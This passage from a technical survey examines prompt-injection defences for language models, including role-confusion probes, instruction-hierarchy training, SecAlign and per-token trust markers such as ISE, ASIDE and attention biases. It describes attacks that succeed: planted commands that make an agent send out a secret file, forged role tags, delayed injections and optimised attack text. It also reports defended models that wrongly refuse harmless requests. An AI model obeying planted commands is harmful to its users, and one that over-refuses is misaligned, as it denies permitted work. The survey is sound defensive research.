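How strongly text scored as system text depended on its position rather than its style. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, scrambled the order of the turns, and inserted a correctly tagged system prompt 100 tokens in. The system prompt scored about 5% for the system role, while untagged text at the beginning scored close to 100%. The score fell almost steadily with distance from the start. Wang and colleagues had found the same preference for early text in a different model by examining its answers.

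#### Role confusion and successful attacks

The probe's readings also predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent running gpt-oss-20b to send out a secret file. The command was always the same, but the text around it varied, and they measured the Userness of the command alone before the model produced any output. The success rate rose from 2% in the group of attempts with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest. Some of the surrounding texts claimed that the command came from a particular source, which could have made them more persuasive for other reasons. After allowing for the claimed source, a ten-point rise in Userness still multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

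They found a similar pattern for attacks written to resemble the model's own reasoning, which succeeded 61% of the time against gpt-oss-20b. When another model reworded the attacks to remove that style but keep the argument, the success rate fell to 10%, and the attacks' average score for the reasoning role fell from 79% to 29%.

The rewording was an experiment, so there is little doubt that style affects whether an attack works. The evidence that style works by confusing the model about roles is weaker, because a new wording could change both the probe's reading and the model's behaviour without one causing the other. To rule this out, researchers would have to change the model's internal state while keeping the text the same. The probes also covered only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and most of the work on attacks used one of them.

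A linear probe also measures only a few directions in the model's internal space. A high Userness score shows that the wording has moved the vector along one of them, but the model could still hold accurate information about the tag elsewhere. Laddha and colleagues' study suggests that something like this happens. Developer messages kept much of their authority over gpt-oss-20b even at the end of the prompt, where the probe results would suggest that the model barely recognizes system text as system text. The comparison is loose, because gpt-oss treats system and developer messages as separate roles.

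#### Reading the role and choosing whom to obey

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, did change the model's internal state. They studied conflicts between system and user instructions, such as a system message asking for JSON and a user asking for plain prose. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in only 10% of these conflicts. From the model's state before it wrote anything, a linear classifier predicted which instruction it would follow with 97% accuracy, compared with 80% for a classifier given only the type of conflict and the phrasing of the two instructions.

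The researchers then added a fixed vector to the model's state at layer 12. On a set of four conflicts, this raised the share of coherent answers that followed the system message from 13% to 53%. The text and tags were unchanged, so at least part of the problem may lie in how the model chooses between instructions rather than in how it identifies their sources. But Llama may still have confused the roles, because the classifier predicted which instruction the model would follow, not the role of either instruction.

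The same experiment shows that a probe's reading can predict behaviour very well without being what causes it. Adding the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised compliance only to 16%.

### Why forged tags still work

Forging a tag can help an attacker even if wording matters much more than tags. Zhan and colleagues found that forged tags worked far better as reserved tokens than as ordinary text on three of four model families. The two findings are compatible if a tag is one cue among several. In Zhan and colleagues' attacks, the forged tag and the wording of the command indicated the same trusted source, so the tag strengthened a reading that the wording already favoured. In Ye and colleagues' tests, the genuine tag and the wording indicated different sources, and the wording had more influence.

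The two studies also measured different things. Zhan and colleagues counted harmful actions, whereas Ye and colleagues' comparison of tags used the probe's readings.

### What a model can learn when tags and wording agree

Conflict validity, or how often a cue is right when cues disagree, suggests why models give tags so little weight. Suppose a model decides whether a passage is a user's request by adding up two cues:

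score = a · tag + b · wording

Each cue is +1 if it points to the user and −1 if it points to a tool, and a positive score means the model treats the passage as a request. If the cues agree in every training example, the score is always (a + b) · tag. Training can then determine the sum of a and b, but not their individual values. A model with a = 9 and b = 1 gets the same scores on these examples as one with a = 1 and b = 9.

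For a planted command, the tag is −1 and the wording is +1, so the score is b − a. The model that relies on tags scores −8 and treats the command as data, while the model that relies on wording scores +8 and treats it as a request. When tag and wording conflict, a genuine tag is always right, but a model can't learn this if its training data contains no such conflicts.

Something other than the examples then has to determine how much the model relies on each cue, such as which cue it already knows. Wang and colleagues suspect that models handle role tags poorly because they see so few of them in pretraining, when they learn from huge amounts of ordinary text. That text is full of questions, requests and answers, so models are already familiar with wording as a cue before they are trained on role tags.

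This argument is an inference from a theory of how people learn languages. Real models don't add up two numbers, and their training data contains some conflicts. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Ye and colleagues tested the argument by varying only how often tags and wording disagree. Wang and colleagues came closest with their swapped examples, in which the type of task conflicted with the role, and resistance to one set of attacks rose from 33% to 96%.

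### Training on conflicts

The obvious response is to train models on conflicts. Researchers at OpenAI, led by Eric Wallace, proposed this in 2024, when they introduced the instruction hierarchy. OpenAI later added developer messages between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the rule as a procedure. It starts with the set B₀ of all possible responses and goes down the ranking. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of role i, then:

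Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that leaves at least one response, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if it does not

If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response satisfies both, so the model should ignore the user's request. Taken literally, though, this rule would let a web page add any instruction that doesn't conflict with a higher-priority one. If the user asks for a summary of the page, the page could also tell the model to upload a password file, because the model can do both. To prevent this, tool output needs a stricter rule that stops it from adding any instructions.

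The ranking is also coarse. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that current systems assign authority by a few role labels, which developers fix during training. Laddha and colleagues instead tried writing a priority number next to each instruction. Reasoning helped most of the Qwen models follow the numbers, but even with only two levels, no model followed the order in 95% of its usable replies. An attacker can also forge numbers in the text, like any other text.

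#### Reinforcement learning against an attacker

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks, such as including the word "kiwi" in every answer, so that a short program could check whether the model had obeyed the higher-ranked message. A second model wrote the lower-ranked message and kept revising it to make GPT-5-Mini fail. Average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and robustness on OpenAI's internal set of prompt injections rose from 44% to 100%.

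Human testers, who could adapt their attacks and earned a bonus for success, broke 36.2% of the tasks before training and 11.7% after it. The model also became slightly worse as a general assistant. Its answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 66% of the time, down from 71%. When the researchers trained an attacker against the finished model, the attacker's success rate gradually rose.

These gains extended to attacks and tasks that were not in the training data, so the model learned more than a list of phrases, but it may not have learned roles. The hostile text was always in the lower-ranked message, because the checking program would not have worked otherwise, so a model could get the same reward by ignoring the lower-ranked message where it conflicted with the higher-ranked one, or by ignoring anything that sounded like an attempt to override instructions.

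Guo and colleagues guarded against one shortcut by adding harmless requests that looked forbidden. Without these, the model's score on tests for needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%. But they did not put override-like wording in a trusted message, which would have separated the two explanations.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an older model, GPT-3.5, on data modelled on the 2024 hierarchy and gave it system instructions to refuse certain requests. Then they added a sentence cancelling the restrictions to either the user's message or the system message. The model should have ignored the sentence in the user's message, but it could reasonably have obeyed it in the system message, because OpenAI's policy is that a later instruction replaces an earlier one of equal rank.

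Before the fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 refused 100% of the time when the sentence came from the user and 74% when it came from the system. Afterwards, the rates were 99.8% and 99.2%. The training made the model less sensitive to roles but left its score against user attacks nearly perfect, so an ordinary injection benchmark would not reveal the difference. The test set had only 50 samples, and GPT-5-Mini might do better.

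*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) argues that most hierarchy training sets concentrate on constraints, such as a required word or format, and neglect cases in which two messages ask for entirely different tasks. Adding conflicts between tasks significantly improved how well models followed the hierarchy in realistic use, even though such conflicts may be rare there. This fits the argument from conflict validity, because a model can learn more from a rare conflict than from many examples in which every cue agrees.

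#### Training on pairs of answers

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, train a model to prefer one answer to another. The prompt x contains a trusted instruction and some data with a second instruction planted in it. The good answer y₊ responds to the trusted instruction, and the bad answer y₋ responds to the planted one. Training minimises:

L = −log σ( β log [π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β log [π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)] )

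Here π is the probability the model gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before this training, σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that sets the scale. The loss falls as the good answer gains probability relative to the bad one. StruQ, an earlier defence, only made the good answer more likely, and optimised attacks still succeeded against it more than half the time. Against SecAlign, most optimised attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time, and hand-written attacks never succeeded.

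However, SecAlign's training data always had the planted instruction at the end. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, found that Llama-3.3-70B had therefore learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In one test, the prompt ended with a user's request to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment, and the model returned an empty answer.

The remedy was to put about half of the planted instructions at the beginning of the data. The model then completed 84.5% of AgentDojo's ordinary agent tasks, up from 15.5%, while the attack success rate rose from 0% to 1.9%. The original 0% was weak evidence of security, because an agent that does almost nothing is hard to hijack. Without any defence, the model completed 59.8% of the tasks and 14.7% of the attacks succeeded.

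Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, found the same pattern in smaller models with StruQ and the original SecAlign. They put two exam questions in one prompt. On questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama 3 with StruQ refused 6% of the questions that came first and 90% of those that came second. Mistral with SecAlign refused 1.1% and 89.6%. Without a defence, neither model refused more than 4% in either position. Because both questions were harmless and in the same prompt, only their position can explain the difference. Single words that are common in attacks also made the defended models refuse harmless requests more often.

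Varying the position removes one shortcut but doesn't show what the model relies on instead. *LocalAlign* (2026) reports that fine-tuned defences still train on planted commands from templates with fixed targets, and that these defences transfer weakly to stronger attacks. Its method generates planted commands whose answers are close to the correct one, so the model trains on commands that don't stand out.

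*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) found another gap in the training of the released 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model. It compared injections that act immediately with ones that take effect in a later turn of the conversation. The training cut the success rate of immediate injections from 18.7% to zero. The delayed ones did nothing when they arrived, but 11.8% succeeded later, after a harmless message from the user. By then the injected text was part of the conversation history, and SecAlign's training had covered only single turns. The text had still come from the same untrusted source, so a model that had learned to judge text by its source would have ignored it in the later turn too.

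## Marking trust in each token's embedding

A case ending is part of the word it marks, unlike a role tag, which leaves the words after it unchanged. The closest equivalent to a case ending in a language model is an embedding that depends on the token's source, so that "send" starts as a different vector in the user's request than in a stranger's web page.

Researchers have built such markers in three main ways. All three mark every token, and only the application can set the mark. They differ in how well the mark lasts through the model's layers and in how far the model acts on it.

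### Adding, rotating and repeating

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, add a learned vector to each token's embedding. Their method, ISE, has one such vector for each of four sources: the system prompt, the user, outside data and the model's own output. The application sends the model a source number hᵢ with each token tᵢ, and the model adds the two matching vectors:

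eᵢ = E_token[tᵢ] + E_source[hᵢ]

Real embeddings contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the embedding of "send" is (3, 1), the vector for the user is (0.5, 0) and the vector for data is (0, −0.5). Then "send" becomes (3.5, 1) in the user's request and (3, 0.5) in a web page. Every other word on the page shifts by the same (0, −0.5), much as every word in a split Warlpiri phrase takes the same *-rlu*. The model learns the four vectors during fine-tuning, along with changes to its other parameters. If each embedding has 4,096 numbers, the four vectors add only 16,384 parameters.

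ASIDE, the scheme from Zverev and colleagues, rotates the embedding of each data token and leaves instruction tokens alone. It splits the embedding into pairs of numbers and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

(x₁, x₂) → (−x₂, x₁)

The pair (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). Its length stays the same, because 3² + 1² and (−1)² + 3² both equal 10. The two versions are also at right angles, because 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. Both facts hold for every pair, so they hold for the whole embedding. In the ISE example, by contrast, the two versions of "send" are only about 6 degrees apart, although training could make the added vectors larger.

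Rotation also preserves the angles between embeddings, so two words with similar embeddings in an instruction still have similar embeddings in data. Giving every word a second, separately learned embedding for use in data would double the size of the embedding table and require a huge amount of training text with labelled sources, whereas ASIDE's rotation is fixed and adds no parameters. When Zverev and colleagues tried eight angles from 22.5 to 180 degrees on Qwen3-8B, 90 degrees gave the best separation. However, a pretrained model needs further training to process rotated embeddings because its original training didn't include them.

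Augmented Intermediate Representations, or AIR, repeats an added mark at every layer. Kariyappa and Suh give each layer j its own table Sⱼ of learned vectors. If token i has trust level kᵢ and enters the layer as the vector xᵢⱼ, the layer works with this vector instead:

x′ᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ + Sⱼ[kᵢ]

The three levels are for instructions, data and the model's response. In Llama-3.1-8B the tables contain about 400,000 numbers, or 0.005% of the model. Position encoding developed in a similar way. Early models added position once, at the input, while most current ones apply it in every layer.

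The size of the mark affects how well the defence works. AIR worked poorly on Qwen2.5-7B at first, which Kariyappa and Suh attribute to that model's much larger internal vectors. The defence improved when training started with marks five times as large.

### The separation score

The standard test of these markers is the SEP score, short for "Should it be Executed or Processed?". Zverev and colleagues devised it as a practical version of their separation formula. The model gets each harmless probe, such as the question about a group of crows, once in the instructions and once in the data. Its answers give two numbers:

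utility = (probes answered in the instructions) / (all items)

separation = (probes answered in the instructions but not in the data) / (probes answered in the instructions)

A high separation score means little without the utility score. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 probes when they appear in the instructions, and still answers 20 of those 80 when they appear in the data. Its utility is 80% and its separation is 60/80, or 75%. Another model might answer only 10 of the 100 probes in the instructions and none in the data. Its separation would be 100%, but with a utility of 10% it would be nearly useless.

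### ASIDE without training on attacks

Zverev and colleagues tested ASIDE on six pretrained models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They trained three versions of each model on the same set of about 51,800 ordinary tasks, none designed as an attack. One version used role tags and a system prompt that explained which part was data, another used ISE, and the third used ASIDE.

ASIDE raised separation by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over role tags. On Qwen3-8B, separation rose from 45.3% to 71.4%. The largest gain was on Mistral 7B, but that model's utility fell from 45.0% to 25.3%. Zverev and colleagues think the drop reflects a brittle utility measure, since Mistral's score on a general helpfulness test rose slightly.

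These gains are surprising because the marker and the wording nearly always agree in ordinary training tasks. By the argument from conflict validity, such training should give a model little reason to use the marker. The rotation probably helps because it changes the form in which the wording reaches the model, as well as adding a cue that competes with the wording. The model learns during training to carry out requests made of unrotated tokens, and this learning may not fully carry over to the same requests in rotated tokens.

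Resistance to attacks improved much less consistently. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, on two sets of indirect injections. BIPIA-text contains instructions hidden in emails, web pages, tables and articles. StruQ-OOD contains attacks meant to make the model print a particular word, with the attack text placed in less usual positions.

| Model | BIPIA-text, tags | BIPIA-text, ISE | BIPIA-text, ASIDE | StruQ-OOD, tags | StruQ-OOD, ISE | StruQ-OOD, ASIDE |
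|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 19.0 | 19.1 | 4.8 | 45.3 | 47.7 | 50.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 15.8 | 16.3 | 3.0 | 54.6 | 54.9 | 51.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.6 | 11.0 | 4.1 | 50.5 | 53.2 | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.3 | 19.2 | 14.5 | 50.2 | 38.8 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.2 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 45.3 | 54.3 | 7.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 11.1 | 3.7 | 0.5 | 24.3 | 55.8 | 10.8 |
| Average | 14.7 | 12.3 | 4.9 | 45.0 | 50.8 | 36.0 |

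On BIPIA-text, ASIDE cut the average attack success rate from 14.7% to 4.9%, and every model improved. On StruQ-OOD, the average fell only from 45% to 36%, and almost all of that drop came from Qwen3 and Mistral. The average for the other four models barely changed (50.2% to 49.4%), and Llama 2 7B got worse. Qwen3's improvement is also hard to measure, because the attack success rate for the version with tags varied widely between runs.

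Some individual results were even worse. On the standard version of StruQ, a plain planted command succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B 21.6% of the time with tags and 36.1% with ASIDE. For direct attacks, ASIDE lowered the average success rate by about nine points on TensorTrust and Gandalf. On a third test set, RuLES, it made no difference on average, but the success rate against Llama 3.1 8B rose from 66.0% to 78.4%.

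### What the rotation does inside the model

The layer-by-layer classifier test on Llama 3.1 8B showed that ASIDE's mark stays easier to read in later layers than the alternatives, so the uneven results do not come from the mark disappearing. In half of the test prompts, Zverev and colleagues replaced the data with a second instruction so that the classifier could not rely on wording. With role tags alone, the model needed several layers before its vectors reliably distinguished instruction tokens from data tokens.

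A model could learn to reverse the rotation in its first few layers and then process the tokens as it would have without it. To check, the researchers gave the same prompts to the ASIDE and tag versions and compared the vectors at the last token. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, started near 0, rose to 0.8 by layer 8 and then fell to about 0.7. For ISE it exceeded 0.9, so the added vector changed the model's later processing less than the rotation did.

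The researchers next looked for an "instruction" feature, a direction in the model's internal space that is active on instructions and inactive on other text. They found one at layer 15 and measured it on 1,000 SEP items with the probe in the data. In the version with tags, the feature was wrongly active on 12% of all data tokens and 39% of probe tokens. With ASIDE, the figures were 5% and 15%.

This is slightly weaker than direct evidence that the model represents rotated commands as less like commands, because ASIDE's feature may partly measure the rotation itself. The researchers found it by comparing unrotated instructions with rotated data. The feature was still active on 15% of the probe tokens, although the application had marked all of them as data.

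Swapping embeddings gives better evidence of cause and effect. Zverev and colleagues took the trained ASIDE model and 1,000 items with the probe in the data, then replaced the probe's rotated embeddings with ordinary ones and changed nothing else in the prompt. The model answered nearly twice as many probes, so the mark does change its behaviour. But correctly marked probes still succeeded more than half as often as wrongly marked ones.

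### Conflicting results for ISE

ISE did little in Zverev and colleagues' tests, but Wu and colleagues had reported large gains. The two studies can be compared closely because both trained Llama 2 13B on ordinary tasks from the Alpaca dataset and used the same four types of StruQ attack. The average attack success rate fell from 49.4% with delimiter tokens to 33.7% with ISE in Wu and colleagues' test, and from 45.3% with tags to 44.2% with ISE in Zverev and colleagues' test.

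Most of the disagreement comes from the strongest of the four attacks. It succeeded against models with ISE about 60% of the time in the first study and almost 99% in the second. The studies used different versions of the Alpaca answers and different training settings, and Zverev and colleagues' tag version also had a prompt explaining which part was data. None of these differences clearly explains the gap. A learned vector has to get its meaning from training, so its effect may depend heavily on how the training goes.

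Wu and colleagues also tested ISE on Llama 3 8B with different training data. When the model was trained on ordinary conversations, ISE cut the average success rate of indirect injections from 49.8% to 25.4%. ISE helped less when the training data included attacks and conflicting instructions, reducing the rate from 22.5% to 17.4%. All their experiments used single exchanges and models of at most 13 billion parameters, and they say that ISE offers limited robustness against adaptive attacks.

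### AIR under optimised attacks

Kariyappa and Suh gave delimiters, ISE and AIR the same training, which makes theirs the fairest comparison of the three. They trained each model first on ordinary tasks, then on tasks with planted instructions. The second stage used either good answers alone or pairs of good and bad answers, as in SecAlign.

Fixed attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time against each of the three methods. Differences appeared when an attacker with access to the model's parameters optimised the attack text. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

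| Model | First stage only | Good answers: delimiters | Good answers: ISE | Good answers: AIR | Pairs: delimiters | Pairs: ISE | Pairs: AIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.5 | 38.0 | 48.1 | 4.1 | 29.1 | 46.6 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.5 | 88.0 | 36.6 | 22.6 | 32.0 | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5 | 77.0 | 19.9 | 11.3 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

AIR did best in every case. Its advantage over ISE was largest on the smallest model, at more than tenfold, and smallest on Llama-3.1-8B with pairs, where AIR had 2.8% and ISE had 4.0%. ISE did worse than delimiters on the smallest model and better on the other two, so marking every token at the input isn't reliably better than marking the boundaries. Repeating the mark at every layer seems to help more.

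The training method mattered about as much as the marker. On Qwen, attacks succeeded slightly less often against delimiter models trained on pairs of answers (32.0%) than against ISE models trained on good answers alone (36.6%), even though the attacks on models trained on pairs had four times as many optimisation steps. AIR also achieved the highest SEP separation for each model and training method, but with good answers alone, its SEP utility on the two larger models could fall below that of a model with no attack training. The attacks only tried to make the model print a set phrase, and none of the tests involved tools or longer conversations.

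### ASIDE in an agent

In October 2026, Shilov and colleagues fitted ASIDE to gpt-oss-20b as a comparison for their own method, which limits attention between trusted and untrusted tokens. They tried eight versions of ASIDE, varying the training data, the training method and which tokens to rotate. The results were poor, but probably not because the researchers misunderstood ASIDE, since three of its developers took part.

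The version they chose separated instructions from data very well. It answered 8.7% of the SEP probes in the data, compared with 71.3% for the original model, and its utility fell only from 93.0% to 89.6%. But it almost stopped working as an agent. It completed 9 of the 95 AgentDojo tasks that contained no attack (about 9%), while the original model completed 63%. On AgentDyn, another set of agent tasks, it completed none of 60.

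Most of these failures happened before the model had read any outside text. In 79 of the 95 tasks, it never got a result from a tool. When asked to carry out the tasks on a to-do list at a web address, it wrote that it was fetching the list but did not call the tool. In another task, it opened a bill but then wrote something resembling a tool call in its reply instead of making the call, so the bill was not paid. None of the eight versions completed more than 11% of the AgentDojo tasks.

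ASIDE also did worse on exam questions when the prompt included worked examples. The table gives percent accuracy on MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro. SecAlign is a useful comparison because it involves retraining but no rotation.

| Model | MMLU, no examples | MMLU, five examples | MMLU-Pro, no examples | MMLU-Pro, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 83.0 | 82.3 | 72.0 | 68.3 |
| With ASIDE | 83.2 | 74.1 | 71.7 | 52.1 |
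| With SecAlign | 82.8 | 54.4 | 71.6 | 59.4 |

### Rotation or retraining?

Shilov and colleagues marked the whole prompt as trusted when they tested exam questions, so ASIDE rotated no tokens. The drop on that test must therefore come from changes that training made to the model's weights. SecAlign's similar losses suggest that any broad retraining on narrow data can cause such a drop. Both methods trained on single exchanges, which look quite different from a prompt full of worked examples.

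A control experiment largely rules out the training data as the cause of the lost tool use. Shilov and colleagues trained one version on the same ordinary tasks without rotation, using LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weights. It completed 64% of the AgentDojo tasks, about the same as the original model. With the rotation, the same training produced a model that completed 8%. The rotation still worked as intended on SEP, where the share of probes in the data that the model answered fell from 80.0% to 2.1%.

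In most of the failed tasks, however, the model's input contained no rotated tokens at the point of failure. The damage therefore seems to come from what the model learned to cope with rotation. One plausible explanation is that reading rotated text required large changes to the weights, and because the training tasks contained no tool calls, nothing stopped those changes from destroying the model's ability to call tools. Including tool calls in training might prevent this, but Shilov and colleagues did not test it. They also had no control without rotation for the fully retrained version, the one they chose.

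The rotation may have caused a different problem more directly. When Shilov and colleagues asked the model to summarise emails, it often picked up words from them but invented the content. In one case, a property firm wanted a proposal for a series of marketing videos, but the summary described a request for an analysis of property tax credits. Resistance to planted commands is of little use if it comes from the model's inability to read the text properly.

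#### Marking without retraining

*Semantic Overlays* (Penman, 2026) avoids both problems by leaving the model's weights unchanged. Small trained networks called adapters alter the vectors of marked tokens at every layer except the first. Penman trained the adapters on Qwen3.5-9B with passages that often contained planted instructions. The correct answer was what the original model had produced without the planted instruction. As a simpler comparison, Penman replaced each adapter with a single learned vector, a setup close to AIR with frozen weights.

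The next table compares these with versions fine-tuned on the same data. Separation and utility are SEP scores, and the last column is the success rate of TensorTrust attacks. All values are percentages.

| Version of Qwen3.5-9B | Separation | Utility | TensorTrust attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.3 | 92.5 | 35.3 |
| Fine-tuned, special tokens around data | 98.1 | 68.4 | 7.7 |
| Fine-tuned, no marker | 97.8 | 63.8 | 11.6 |
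| Frozen, one vector per layer | 98.4 | 92.9 | 13.1 |
| Frozen, adapters | 98.8 | 93.1 | 6.4 |

The frozen versions separated instructions from data as well as the fine-tuned ones and lost no utility. With the adapters, the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo fell from 12.8% to zero, and the model completed ordinary tasks within a percentage point of its original rate. Marking every token therefore doesn't have to impair an agent's tool use. Penman also found that an adapter at the first layer made the model worse at quoting marked text. This is consistent with the misread emails, since ASIDE makes its whole change before the first layer.

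The model in the row without a marker had no information about where any text came from, yet it scored 97.8% for separation on SEP. Its training examples resembled the SEP items, so it could learn to ignore requests that didn't fit the main task. Its low utility shows that it often ignored such requests in the instructions too. A high separation score after this kind of training is therefore not evidence that the model uses a trust marker. This objection applies less to ASIDE's original scores, because ASIDE's training tasks contained no planted probes.

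Penman also found errors in the tests. The published SEP grader counts a short answer as present when its letters occur inside an unrelated word. Correcting this raised the adapters' separation only from 97.2% to 98.8%. Penman also reports three defects in the code behind ASIDE's TensorTrust results, so those figures are less certain than the others.

### A legible mark can still fail

A classifier can detect ISE's mark perfectly at the input, but in Zverev and colleagues' tests ISE barely reduced attacks on BIPIA-text and did worse than role tags on StruQ-OOD. ASIDE's mark was easier to detect than ISE's at every later layer, yet about half of the StruQ-OOD attacks still worked on four of the six models. In both cases the mark was present, but the models had not learned to carry out or ignore requests based on it.

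A language model can learn to recognize a mark without learning how it should affect the meaning of the text, whereas a child who learns the Latin ending *-um* learns both at once. Penman trained one set of marks to look to the model like visual features, such as blue underlining, and the model could accurately report which passages had them. Another mark made the model treat code in one programming language as if it were Python. The mark that stopped planted commands needed its own training examples, in which the right response was to ignore the commands.

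Even that training did not cover every attack. Penman gave an attacker access to the model's weights and let it optimise the wording of planted commands. The application still marked every token of the attacker's text, and no wording could remove the marks, but the attack succeeded on 72% of 50 items. Training the adapters further against such attacks reduced the success rate to 14%.

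## Using trust markers to limit attention

A model can ignore the markers described in the last section, much as a listener can override a case ending. But a designer can also use markers to change the model's computation directly. Information moves between tokens only through attention, so a rule that lowers attention to untrusted tokens limits how much of their content reaches the answer.

### A bias on attention scores

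An attention head computes a score for each pair of tokens, where token i draws information from token j. If the two tokens have trust levels rᵢ and rⱼ, the rule adds a number from a small table B, which has one row and one column for each level:

scoreᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + B[rᵢ, rⱼ]

The softmax step raises e to the power of each score and then divides by the total. Adding a bias B to a token's score therefore multiplies its weight by e^B before the division. A bias of −2.3 multiplies the weight by about 0.1.

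Suppose a head is choosing between two tokens with equal scores, one from the user's request and one from a web page. Without a bias, each gets half of the attention. If the bias multiplies the web token's weight by 0.1, the shares become:

trusted: 1 / (1 + 0.1) = 0.91

untrusted: 0.1 / (1 + 0.1) = 0.09

The bias only limits a web token's attention relative to the user's token. If the page had 50 tokens with the same score as the user's, together they would still get 83% of the attention, compared with 98% without the bias. A web token can also cancel the bias if its own score is 2.3 points higher than the user's. An attacker can change these scores by rewording the text, though not the label.

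A bias of minus infinity would close both gaps, because it reduces the attention weight to exactly zero. *Can AI Keep a Secret?* (Gupta, 2025) proposes such a mask with five trust levels and states a theorem that no token can affect the final vector of a more trusted one. However, the mask as printed stops less trusted tokens from attending to more trusted ones, and the theorem requires the opposite.

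Reversing the mask would repair the theorem but would not protect the answer from planted commands. In Gupta's scheme, the model's output takes the lowest trust level of anything before it. Once a web page is in the prompt, the answer has the same trust level as the page and can attend to all of it, including any commands planted there. Gupta reports that none of 346 attack prompts succeeded, but the theorem can't explain that result. A mask that stopped the answer from attending to the page would also prevent the model from summarising it.

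### One table for the whole model

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues used a finite bias in a design they call Provenance-Aware Transformers. The design uses the four trust levels described earlier, from 0 for the operator to 3 for outside content. As in ISE, the model adds a learned vector for each token's trust level to that token's embedding. Every attention head in every layer also uses the same four-by-four bias table.

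Two entries in the table start at a large negative value, and the rest start at zero. One reduces how much the model's output draws on outside content. The other reduces how much the user's text draws on it, because a user's message that comes after a web page could absorb a planted command and pass it on to the answer. The operator's instructions need no such entry because they come first, and tokens can draw only on what comes before them. Training then adjusts the whole table.

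The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to work with the new components by training on 105,000 ordinary conversations, exam questions, maths problems and coding tasks. Two extra penalties push the operator and user vectors towards right angles to each other and keep the operator's vector longer than the user's. The second stage uses 60,200 examples, about 24,000 of which contain a planted instruction. The correct answer is always the one that would fit the task if the planted text were absent.

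Skipping the first stage hardly changed the attack success rates, but it made the model much less useful. A judge preferred the fully trained Llama 3 8B's answers to the original model's 48.8% of the time, compared with 28.7% when the first stage was skipped (50% would mean equal quality).

The next table gives attack success rates, in percent, for four versions of Llama 3 8B. The SEP items resemble the training data, while the other three sets contain tasks and attacks that were not in it.

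| Version | SEP | PI-Attack | DataSentinel | Math-Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.5 | 21.3 | 24.1 | 17.2 |
| Same training data, no markers or bias | 0.8 | 2.3 | 8.6 | 0.3 |
| Full design | 0.7 | 0.03 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Full design with the bias removed | 72.0 | 77.8 | 89.7 | 67.6 |

Zhang and colleagues trained four models, and with the full design, no more than 0.05% of injections succeeded on any of the three unseen sets. The training data alone accounts for much of the improvement on Llama, but less on Mistral 7B, where 17.8% of PI-Attack injections still succeeded without the markers and bias. The differences on DataSentinel involve few cases. Its percentages are all multiples of 1/58, so 8.6% probably represents five successful attacks.

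The design depends heavily on the bias, as the last row shows. Removing the bias left the label in every token's embedding, but attacks succeeded far more often than against the original model. This is probably because the bias hid most of the planted commands during the second stage of training, so the model rarely obeyed one by mistake and had little chance to learn to ignore commands it could read.

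#### Labels that locate the attack

These results depend heavily on which tokens are labeled untrusted. To build the second-stage data, Zhang and colleagues inserted each planted instruction at a random point in a passage. They gave the instruction level 3 and left the rest of the passage at level 2, the level for users and other trusted content. The labels therefore mark exactly where the attack begins and ends.

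A real application rarely has this information. It can record that a web page came from an untrusted source, but it usually can't identify which of the page's sentences is the planted command. If it could, it could delete the command before passing the page to the model. On test items labelled like the training data, deleting every level 3 token would also reduce the attack success rate to zero, without removing any of the passage the model needs for its task.

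The SEP test items were constructed in the same way as the training data. For the three unseen sets, Zhang and colleagues do not state which tokens they labelled as untrusted. The closest they come is in a later experiment, where they placed harmful requests "in the same Ring3 channel as ordinary prompt injections" (ring 3 is their name for level 3) and the legitimate task in other rings. This suggests that they also labelled only the injected text as untrusted in the earlier tests.

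If so, the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is also uneven, because the labels marked the attack text for the full design, while the version without markers had to identify it unaided. This extra information would then explain part of the large gap on Mistral.

If Zhang and colleagues instead labelled whole passages as untrusted, the model would have had to do tasks such as sentiment classification on text it could barely attend to. Its accuracy on those tasks would then matter most, but they report no accuracy for any task whose answer depends on level 3 text. Their usefulness test compared the model's answers to 805 open-ended requests with the original model's, and did not measure whether the model could extract facts from an untrusted document.

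They acknowledge that the design suppresses everything at level 3, so it would suppress legitimate retrieved content along with injections. They suggest dividing retrieved documents into trusted and untrusted levels. This helps when an application knows which sources are reliable, but not when a single page contains both the facts the user wants and a planted command. The experiments therefore don't show whether the model can read untrusted text without obeying it, which is the purpose of a trust marker.

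#### Attacks on the shared table

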